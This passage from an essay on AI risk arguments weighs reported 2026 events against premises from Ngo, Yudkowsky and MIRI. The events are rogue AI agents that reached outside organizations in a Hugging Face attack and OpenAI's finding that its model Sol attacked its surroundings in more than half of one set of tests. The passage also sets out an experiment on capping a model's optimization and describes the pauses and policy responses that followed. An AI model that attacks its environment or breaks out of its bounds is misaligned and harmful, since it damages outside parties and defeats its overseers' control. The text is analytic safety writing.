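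To test premise 4 fairly, developers could train one copy of a base model as usual and limit another with something like a quantilizer's cap, then give both the same long tasks with the same opportunities to go out of bounds. If the limited copy stayed in bounds but failed the hard tasks, that would support the premise for those tasks. If it did nearly as well as the ordinary copy, the premise would look weaker.

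### Who changed course

In 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names the attack and the early evidence about Astra as the two developments that had made the company's work on safeguards more urgent. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Elon Musk and several other AI company leaders supported them.

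Public authorities also reacted. A US Senate subcommittee scheduled a hearing on attacks by rogue AI agents. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a bill in New York City would prohibit deploying an AI model without independent certification.

People, not AI systems, designed and carried out all of these steps, after seeing what AI systems could do and had done. This gives some support to Ngo's suggestion that alarming demonstrations might persuade decision-makers to slow down. Changing minds also took far less optimization than Yudkowsky expected.

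The demonstrations weren't safe, however. Several of these agents reached outside organizations, whereas Ngo may have had in mind a harmless system misbehaving in a sealed laboratory. OpenAI's finding that Sol attacked its surroundings in more than half of one set of tests is arguably more informative than the original incident. But it came after the incident and drew on it, so we can't tell whether a contained test alone would have had the same effect.

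The response was also small by the argument's standards. A two-week pause is about 2 per cent of the two years that MIRI expects careful developers to have. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. The calls to slow down were not binding, and at this stage they were mostly statements of intent. They could become part of what Critch calls a pivotal process if they lead to enforceable rules in several countries.

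Competition, meanwhile, gave OpenAI a reason not to slow down. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* says OpenAI spent millions of dollars of computing power on the Clay Institute's problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. The rumour was false. OpenAI says it began the Navier–Stokes effort on 1 September, the same day it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and promised to slow down whenever its protections weren't sufficient.
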